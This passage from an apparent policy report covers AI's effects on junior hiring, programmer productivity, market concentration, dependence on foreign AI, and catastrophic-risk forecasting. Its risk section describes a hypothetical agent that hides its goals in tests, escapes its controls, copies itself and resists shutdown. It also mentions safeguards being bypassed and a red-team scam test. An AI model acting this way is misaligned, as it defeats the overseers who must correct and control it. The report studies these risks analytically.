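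The disagreement is mostly about whether AI caused the decline. In Denmark, young workers' share of employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, and the data rule out an effect there of more than a third of a percentage point. Adoption could therefore explain a fall of at most

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

in young workers' share across all workplaces. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption explains less than a quarter of it. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors.

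The comparison is weaker evidence against other explanations. Employers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it. That would reduce hiring in both groups of workplaces, so the comparison would miss it. Some workers in the comparison group also used AI. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training.

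Humlum and Vestergaard argue that AI's effects on non-adopters must be small, partly because 99.5% of them said AI hadn't changed their earnings. This is persuasive evidence about pay but weak evidence about hiring, because the survey went to people who already had jobs in these occupations.

The Danish data end in December 2024, before programmers widely used the AI agents that now write much of their code. Since then, the American gap has grown from 13 points, on the measure used for the survey comparison, to about 20 by mid-2026. AI could have had an effect after the Danish data end, but the wider American gap isn't proof of one.

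Researchers have tested some other possible causes. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the American gap at 18 points, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may not suit office work. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only to 15 points. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

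On this evidence, AI has probably contributed to the American shortfall, but nobody knows by how much. A ministry could still reasonably pay for entry-level training, because young people who can't find work need help whatever the cause. Taxing AI would require better evidence, because it would help them only if AI is what keeps firms from hiring.

The most useful next step would be to repeat the Danish study with data from 2026 and ask about agents as well as chatbots. The American researchers can't do this with their current data because ADP removes firms' names.

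### Two studies of programmers

Researchers can observe work directly if a company lets them see its records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

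The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. But other things had also changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

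Even this figure is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use AI more.

A public target also gives people a reason to split one change into several pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so that doesn't seem to have happened. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

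The extra work fell on code reviewers, who each had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss security flaws that nobody had noticed yet.

This company let its staff use AI without limit and wanted the experiment to work, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers a much broader group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Because many of today's apparent non-adopters may use AI privately, the study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

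Demirer and colleagues found that developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had multiplied in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any.

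The study can't directly measure the software's quality, and it leaves out most of the programs that companies write for their own use. It could therefore miss large gains from AI at a bank that published no apps.

### Why faster work doesn't always produce more

Suppose a team spends ten hours writing the code for each release and another ten reviewing and testing it. AI then makes the writing 2.8 times as fast. A release now takes

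10 ÷ 2.8 + 10 ≈ 13.6 hours

instead of 20, so the team can produce about 47% more releases in the same time. Even if writing took no time at all, the team could only double its output, because each release would still need ten hours of checking. The gain is smaller still if the checkers need longer to understand code that no colleague wrote.

Economists call the slow stage a weak link. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra AI output can make up for scarce human effort, which is called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more code is useless without more people to check it, and the higher the value, the more easily code can replace human effort. Their estimate is 0.25, so human work still limits final output quite tightly.

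A company can loosen that limit by letting AI do the checking, as the company in He and colleagues' study largely did. Its output then rises faster, but fewer people understand the software it sells. When a bank reports that AI has doubled its programmers' output, its regulator should ask whether fewer people now understand the bank's software.

Output can also stall because customers don't want more of it. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks. That could well improve their work, but it doesn't change recorded hours and may never appear in productivity statistics.

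A finance ministry would greatly overestimate growth if it applied the gain in code commits to the whole economy. It would also be wrong to assume that the stages AI cannot yet do will keep limiting output, because output could jump once AI can do them. A later section covers forecasts of when AI might automate all of these stages.

### Competition and financial stability

Competition authorities often begin with market shares. They square each company's percentage share and add the results to get the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 American merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

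For AI, the answer depends heavily on which layer of the market the authority measures. Suppose ten firms sell chatbots to banks and each has 10% of the market. The index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which looks healthy. But if eight of the firms rent the same underlying model and the other two rent a second one, the index for models is

80² + 20² = 6,800.

Market shares also don't show how hard it is to switch. An authority needs to know what customers would have to rebuild if they changed models, whether contracts tie them to one supplier, and which cloud companies own stakes in the developers they serve. Joachim Nagel's complaint about Mythos in the first section was about access, which market shares would not have revealed. The next section covers the other problems raised by the concentration of supply between countries.

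Central banks worry about similar dependence on AI suppliers because a failure at one supplier could disrupt many banks at once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) studied how supervisors could track this dependence in *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (FSB, 2025). Its case study of AI suppliers looks at criticality (which services would stop if a supplier failed), concentration (how many banks use it) and substitutability (how quickly they could replace it).

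If an AI model approves payments at 40 banks and takes six months to replace, its failure could cause a crisis, even if it accounts for very little of the banks' spending. The failure would be only a nuisance if most of the banks could replace the model in an hour.

The FSB also lists market correlations among the dangers. If many investment firms rely on similar models, they may all sell at once. Supervisors could look for this by comparing firms' trades on volatile days, though firms can also sell together because they are reacting to the same news.

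AI can threaten financial stability even through investors who never use it. In August 2026 the FSB warned that borrowing in bond and stock markets, combined with high valuations, market concentration and optimism about AI, could make a fall in prices worse. Central banks can track this risk with familiar measures, such as share prices relative to profits, the weight of a few companies in the stock market, and how much investors have borrowed. These measures show how much investors could lose, but are poor at predicting when prices will fall.

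The letter to finance ministers that month also warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and so undermine confidence across the financial system. Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that by October the FSB had finished a set of sound practices for adopting AI.

### The data that authorities lack

Many financial authorities are still at an early stage of monitoring AI. The law firm A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption* (2025) lists the obstacles: no agreed definition of AI, data gaps, and difficulty judging how critical an AI service is. Without a shared definition, one bank may count a spam filter as AI while another reports only its chatbots, and the supervisor can't add up their answers.

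A competition authority also needs to know which model each product runs on, what the seller pays to use that model and how often customers switch. Companies treat most of this information as confidential. An authority can often demand it during a merger review or a formal market study, but by then the market may already be concentrated among a few suppliers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a labour ministry would ideally have frequent records of everyone's employment, including their ages and occupations. The main American surveys either don't collect all of this or have too few people in each group. Private payroll data help fill the gap, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes regular updates on its *Canaries dashboard*. But a ministry that relies on these data needs the payroll company to keep sharing its records, and the company's clients may not be representative of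 all employers.

Even perfect employment records wouldn't show which employers use AI. A ministry could add a few questions to a survey it already runs, asking what each workplace uses AI for, when the employer began using it, and whether the employer has put off hiring because it expects AI to do the work. Statisticians could then link the answers to tax records under the confidentiality rules they already follow. The question about delayed hiring would add almost nothing to the survey's cost, and delayed hiring is the possibility the Danish study was least able to test.

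## Measuring a country's dependence on foreign AI

The digital sovereignty office in the first section worried about what a foreign supplier could do to the services that rely on it. Most published figures measure where the world's AI computers are, which is easier to find out but a poor guide to who could cut off a hospital's access to AI. The office also needs to find out who controls each part of a service and how long the country would take to replace it.

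### Four meanings of sovereignty

People who call for AI sovereignty want different things. Some want their country to own the whole supply chain, from chips to finished models. Not even the United States does, since American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan, which rely on Dutch machines. Lawyers tend to mean that only the country's own courts decide what happens to its data and services. A procurement officer may only want to be able to switch suppliers quickly. A culture ministry may care most about how models behave, including which languages they handle well and what children learn from them about the country's history.

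Published definitions mix these aims. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern strategically important AI in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, computing power, model adaptation and safety controls. It describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts more weight on day-to-day operation and considers a country sovereign if it can observe its systems, make decisions about them and act on those decisions within the limits of its power supply, water and networks.

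A country can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. A ministry that rents two interchangeable American models owns neither, but it can switch suppliers quickly. A country that keeps all its data within its borders may have strong legal control over it, while a foreign company decides what the model refuses to discuss.

For most public services, the ability to switch to another AI model probably matters most, because it limits the damage from losing one, whatever the cause. But a ministry with two American models would lose both if the US government ordered both companies to stop supplying them.

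### Where dependence arises

Suppose a public hospital uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters. The chatbot runs on advanced chips. According to the United Nations panel, one company has at least 80% of the world market at each of three steps in making them: Nvidia in the United States for design, ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in East Asia for production. The chips sit in a data centre, which needs land, electricity and cooling, and a cloud company rents out the computers. The three largest cloud companies have over 60% of the world market, and three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European market, according to Agence Europe.

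The hospital also needs a model. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The hospital needs data too, including its patients' records and enough text in the local language for the model to write that language well. It also needs engineers who could move the chatbot to another model, and testers who could tell whether the new one was safe.

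Losing access to foreign AI harms a country at different speeds in different layers of the supply chain. A cloud company can stop a service within minutes. A country that loses its chip deliveries keeps the chips it has but falls behind over several years. A shortage of engineers makes every other failure last longer, though it doesn't stop anything by itself.

### A concentration index for computing power

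The previous section used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure concentration among companies. The same calculation works for countries. In the UN panel's figures for the 500 largest known clusters, which the first section mentioned, the United States has 75% of the computing power and China 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. The first two shares give

75² + 15² = 5,625 + 225 = 5,850.

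The remaining 10% would add 10² = 100 to the index if a single country hosted all of it, and almost nothing if it were spread thinly across many countries. The index is therefore between 5,850 and 5,950 out of 10,000. This is more concentrated than an equal split between two countries, which would produce an index of 5,000.

The narrow range makes the index look more precise than it is. The panel took its shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data are from March 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the data, estimates that they cover only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity. It believes the distribution is broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset. Synergy Research Group estimates the American share of worldwide computing capacity at only 54%. If China still had 15% and many countries shared the rest, the index would be about 3,100, which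 is still high but little more than half the first figure.

The index also describes the world, not any particular country. Even if it were calculated for one country's use, it would give the same score of 10,000 to a country that runs all its public services on its own computers and to one that runs them all on computers in a single foreign country. An office that wants to measure its dependence should calculate what share of its services runs on each country's technology, and report the domestic share separately.

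### Location and control

A government can claim authority over a data centre because it is on the government's territory or because one of the country's companies runs it. Two governments can therefore claim authority over the same data centre. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to identify the operators of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of investment. Among projects that reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the projects by value, though the researchers think that figure is too low because Chinese projects publish less information.

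The researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the investment. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 84%. If the unknown operators resembled the known ones, it would be

48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75%.

These figures are rough because the researchers relied on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 and used investment as a stand-in for computing power. Still, they are good evidence that opening a data centre at home may not give a government much more control. Similarly, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that keeping data in the country can make a government look more independent than it is.

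That work also divides the world into a "Compute North", which has enough cloud computing power to develop AI, a "Compute South", which can mainly run models that others have developed, and a "Compute Desert", which has no meaningful capacity. Countries in the desert can still use AI by renting computers abroad, but they have very little control over it.

### The Cloud Sovereignty Framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is an attempt to give buyers a way to score control. It assesses suppliers against eight objectives and produces an assurance level and a weighted score.

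The levels run from 0 to 4. At level 0, companies outside the EU have exclusive control. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends on foreign parties in important ways. At level 3, foreign control is marginal, and at level 4, the EU has complete control with no critical foreign dependencies. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets a supplier's overall level at the lowest it gets on any objective.

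To calculate the score, the buyer divides a supplier's points on each objective by the maximum available, multiplies by the objective's weight and adds up the results. The supplier in this table is an invented European company that runs an American developer's model in its own data centres in Spain.

| Objective | Weight | Share of available points | Contribution to score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
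| Strategic (ownership, financing, EU ties) | 15% | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 40% | 4 | 1 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Operational | 15% | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 40% | 8 | 2 |
| Technology (openness, standards) | 15% | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 100% | 5 | 4 |
| Overall | 100% | | 58 | 1 |

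The supplier's weakness is legal, because an American export order could apply to the model. If the buyer requires level 2, it must reject this supplier, even though a rival with a score of 45 might qualify. If the supplier fixed only that weakness, and its share of the legal points rose from 40% to 60%, its score would rise only from 58 to 60, but it would become eligible. The Commission is right to put the level before the score, because a supplier with no legal points could in theory score 90.

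Level 2 was the minimum in the Commission's own tender, and it still leaves considerable risk. According to the guidance, if a level 2 supplier loses access to the underlying technology, its service continues but gets no more updates or security patches. The hospital's chatbot would keep working but become less safe over time. Level 2 also doesn't require AI designed in Europe, a requirement that begins at level 3. The Commission admits that level 4 isn't realistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It also admits that checking bidders' self-declarations takes a lot of work.

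In April 2026 the European Commission awarded cloud contracts worth €180 million to four groups of suppliers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). One group uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud. The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) interprets this as a sign that foreign technology can count as sovereign if the rules for running it are strict enough.

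Two months later, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) proposed extending the idea to public bodies across the EU. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq sets out the proposal's own four assurance levels. The Commission expects about 70% of existing public-sector work to need only the first level, which mainly requires keeping data and infrastructure in the EU. Around a fifth would need the second, where a foreign-controlled supplier must show that it can keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. The remaining tenth would need the top two levels, which American companies could hardly reach without a European partner or a major restructuring. The EU is unlikely to adopt the law before 2027, and the levels may change.

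### A withdrawal test

A sovereignty score describes the supplier, but a minister also needs to know what would happen to the public. In a withdrawal test, officials assume that a supplier or its government cuts off access tomorrow morning. For every public service that uses the supplier, they work out what stops, how long people can cope without it and how long a replacement would take. A small country's results might look like this, with invented numbers:

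| Service | What happens without the model | Longest tolerable outage | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of emergency calls | Callers wait for an interpreter | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Hospital discharge letters | Doctors write them by hand | 14 days | 7 days |
| Tax office chatbot | People telephone instead | 60 days | 30 days |
| Sorting of benefit claims | Families wait longer for money | 30 days | 90 days |

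Two services fail the test. Benefit claims have the longest gap, at 60 days, but the emergency line needs attention first because someone could die within the hour. It needs a backup that is already running, such as interpreters on call or a second model.

The table is also too optimistic, because it assumes that each agency has its own engineers. If one team has to replace all four systems in the order shown, it finishes the emergency line on day 3, the letters on day 10, the chatbot on day 40 and the benefits system on day 130. Families would then be without the benefits system for 100 days longer than they can cope, and testing each service separately would not reveal this.

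Officials should repeat the exercise for different causes of a cut-off. Competitors can take over if one company goes bankrupt, but if a foreign government orders the cut-off, every supplier from that country may have to stop at once, so the backup has to come from outside that country. Officials could also switch a service off for an afternoon to check the estimates, since agencies may not know which of their suppliers use the model.

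### What happened in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-purpose model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

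The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic added a safety filter, and a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity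 News (2026).

In the invented country above, a 19-day outage would have harmed only the emergency line, because the tax and benefits offices could have coped for longer and the hospital would have had its replacement in time. Even the emergency line might have avoided harm, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. The model was also only three days old, so few public services could have come to depend on it. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much damage a cut-off does. It is much better evidence about warning time, which was zero, and about the supplier's goodwill, which made no difference. Nobody could have known on the first day that access would return within three weeks.

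Governments other than the supplier's own can also disrupt access to technology. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A country that assessed its risks by looking only at its suppliers' home governments, in this case the United States, would have missed this one.

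A restriction can affect a country's plans even if it never takes effect. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, but a country planning a data centre that spring had to consider whether it would get the chips. A company can also restrict access on its own, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Officials should record the cause, warning time and length of each such case, because even a dozen cases would give better estimates for the withdrawal test than guessing would.

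### Open-weight models as a backup

Nobody can revoke an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded. The government can also keep sensitive data on its own computers and adapt the model to local languages and laws, which gives it some say in how the model behaves. These features make open-weight models a natural backup. In hacking tests, British government testers found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones (see the earlier section). If the gap is similar for ordinary writing, the hospital would hardly notice it in a discharge letter, but it might matter a great deal to an agency defending the power grid against attackers who have the newest models.

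Downloading a model removes only part of a government's dependence on foreign AI. The government still needs chips, electricity and people who can run the system. If it runs a Chinese model on an American cloud, it has to consider the actions of two foreign governments. The developer can also stop publishing new versions, and the model then slowly goes out of date. The UN panel points out that outsiders can adapt an open-weight model but can't reproduce it, because the developer doesn't release everything used to build it.

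The main argument against open-weight models is safety. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer can't see or stop this. The panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of open-weight models as "almost none". For closed models, that ability is as high as it can be, but still insufficient. As open-weight models become more capable, a model that a hospital downloads and relies on to operate could also help someone attack the hospital.

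This is a stronger argument against releasing a dangerous model than against using one that is already public. A criminal can download the model whether or not the hospital does, so the hospital adds almost nothing to the danger. But a government that pays a national company to build and release a new frontier model might give criminals an ability they didn't have, so it should test the model for dangerous abilities first and be prepared to keep it closed. For backups, governments can mostly use models that others have released, as long as they add their own safeguards and have staff to maintain them.

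### Is sovereignty worth the money?

There are good arguments against spending on AI sovereignty. A national data centre may end up controlled by a foreign operator, and Richardson and colleagues suggest that some countries might do better to spend on AI applications or training workers. Computing power has the largest environmental impact of any part of sovereign AI, which is a serious problem in a country short of water or electricity. A small country may also spend a lot of money training a model that is worse than one it could download for free.

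Some sovereignty rules also look like protection for local companies. The Commission's framework gives credit for investment and jobs in the EU, neither of which keeps a hospital's chatbot running during a dispute. Under the proposed law, a supplier bidding for a tender could get up to 15 of 120 points for "Union added value", such as research and manufacturing in Europe. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), CISPE, which represents European cloud providers, welcomes the stricter levels but complains that suppliers could use subcontractors to get around them. Its members would gain from tighter rules, though it may still be right about the loophole.

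The reply is that a country buys sovereignty as insurance, and that insurance looks wasteful in any year without a fire. Suppose a cut-off has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost a country €200 million without a backup or €40 million with one. The backup saves, on average,

0.05 × (200 − 40) = €8 million a year.

If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5%, a standby contract for €3 million a year is well worth the price. A national data centre that costs €100 million a year is worth it only if it brings other benefits or the yearly chance is above 62%. The 5% is the least reliable figure in this calculation because there have been so few cases.

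The calculation leaves out bargaining power. A country that can manage without a supplier is harder to threaten, so a backup meant for a cut-off may also prevent one. The UN panel argues that better access to computing power around the world would weaken the "coercive power" of withdrawing it, and suggests that coalitions of countries may need to pool money, energy and talent to develop AI. Pooling makes more sense than building dozens of national models. But a partner can also withdraw, so the members would need to agree in advance who keeps running what if one leaves.

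On this evidence, the cheap measures are easy to justify: contracts that allow quick switching, a tested backup for the few services that can't wait, and engineers who know how to use it. Whether a country should own data centres and train national models depends much more on its size and on how likely it thinks a long cut-off is.

### Countries that can't test what they import

A country with a reliable supplier and a good backup may still not know whether either model is safe for its people. The UN panel writes that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. Even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. The problem is worse in poorer countries, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major international discussions on governing AI.

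Regulators can't rely only on tests done in other countries. The panel reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse. For example, a tester in London might never think to try an East African scam that involves mobile money and messages in a local language.

A regulator can begin without a large laboratory. Staff in Kenya could collect 300 varied requests for help carrying out mobile-money scams, written in Swahili by people who know how such scams work, and send them to each model on sale. If a model refused all 300, staff could be fairly confident that it would help with fewer than about 1% of similar requests. If it helped with 60, they would have evidence to show the supplier of a problem that English tests could miss. Neighbouring countries could share the requests and the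 cost.

The supplier may change the model a week later, so a government that buys AI services could require advance notice of major changes and two more months of access to the old version, which is long enough to send the 300 requests again.

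## Estimating the risk of global catastrophe

A regulator in Kenya can collect real examples of phone scams, which happen every day, and see if an AI model helps with them. But AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so anyone estimating the likelihood of one has to work from partial evidence. Analysts can split a catastrophe into steps and look for evidence on each, ask well-informed people for a probability, or build a model that calculates one. The resulting probabilities vary enormously, and some researchers argue that governments shouldn't use them at all.

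### Four routes to catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model that can help make one, the event is the release of the pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Splitting a risk into smaller steps makes it easier to see which steps lack evidence.

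For deliberate misuse to cause a pandemic, someone must want to kill many people, get access to a capable model and get useful help from it. They must then make the pathogen and release it, and it must spread faster than health services can respond. At least one group has had the intent without AI. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. Access is also realistic, since British testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. The laboratory trial described earlier found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit, and there is no public case of an attacker making a pathogen with AI's help.

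Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. In the sudden version, a developer trains an AI agent that pursues a goal the developer did not intend. The agent conceals this during tests, escapes its controls, acquires money or computing power, copies itself and resists being shut down. It then harms people or permanently removes their control over important decisions.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and a model's ability to copy itself. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for six properties, including deception and self-preservation, "weakly plausible". Evidence on copying conflicted, so they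 called it "speculative". The evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, though more generous scoring could reverse that result.

Their overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, so a regulator can't convert it into a probability. The evidence also covers only models released up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial settings. The break-ins of 2026 affected real companies, so they are better evidence that agents can get out of a test and do damage. But in none of the incidents described earlier did an agent keep itself running while people tried to stop it. Researchers may never be able to test that step realistically, because no responsible laboratory would let a dangerous model try to spread across the internet. Uuk and colleagues warn against treating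 this gap in the evidence as a sign that models lack the ability.

In the gradual version, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, until nobody understands those decisions well enough to take them back. This version doesn't involve an AI escaping. Its early stage is easy to observe. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as developers used more AI. The prediction that people will eventually be unable to take decisions back rests on the argument that organisations which keep people in charge will lose to competitors that don't.

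The third route is a conflict that escalates to nuclear war. An AI system that an army uses to detect threats or choose targets could make a mistake or leave leaders less time to decide, and they could then misread the situation. Armies already use AI for targeting, and warning systems have failed before. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. With AI, leaders could act before someone like Petrov has checked the warning. AI could also catch more false alarms, and there is no good evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

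The fourth route is an extreme concentration of power. A government, company or small group that gets far ahead in AI could use it to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. That group could then ignore courts and elections, and nobody could remove it. Coups have happened many times, and computing power is already highly concentrated, as the previous section showed. But no ruler has replaced an army or a civil service with AI, and only argument supports the claim that such a regime could last indefinitely. Forecasts of human extinction leave out this outcome, which might kill few people but still count as existential because humanity could permanently lose its prospects.

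### Asking experts for a probability

Most of the later steps have never happened, so analysts ask specialists to judge how likely they are. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine these judgements. The organisers first write a question with a definite answer. The largest tournament on the subject asked whether AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000 by a given date, because "Will AI cause a disaster?" is too vague.

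In one common method, each expert works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then compare and discuss their reasons and estimate again. Working alone first keeps the most senior or talkative person from setting everyone else's starting point. The discussion can bring out facts that only one expert knew.

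Small changes in wording can greatly change people's estimates. When researchers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave different examples, it was one in 15 million. Replying to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the institute's staff said that the wording probably affected specialists and experienced forecasters less, but the survey hadn't tested them.

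Organisers also need to reward accuracy. For short-term questions they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Forecasters who correctly predict extinction could not be rewarded afterwards, and few can wait until 2100 to be scored on other long-term questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback comes so slowly.

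One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. This encourages careful thought if such thought leads everyone towards the truth, but it also rewards forecasters for repeating a mistake they all share.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other relevant subjects. They first made forecasts on their own, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid prizes for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

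On human extinction from AI by 2100, the two groups gave these answers:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The specialists' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups also differed widely on extinction from all causes, with a median estimate of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Their estimates were closest for nuclear war.

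Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

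The format may have contributed. Some participants later complained that the discussions were slow and spread over too many questions, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of the expert group had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

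The two groups also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do.

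The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached gold level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

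This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slow progress, but it doesn't prove the specialists right about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The next batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

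### Forecasts in 2026

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are dated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer views from a different panel, surveyed in April and May. The survey used a different definition of AGI, which left out physical work. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

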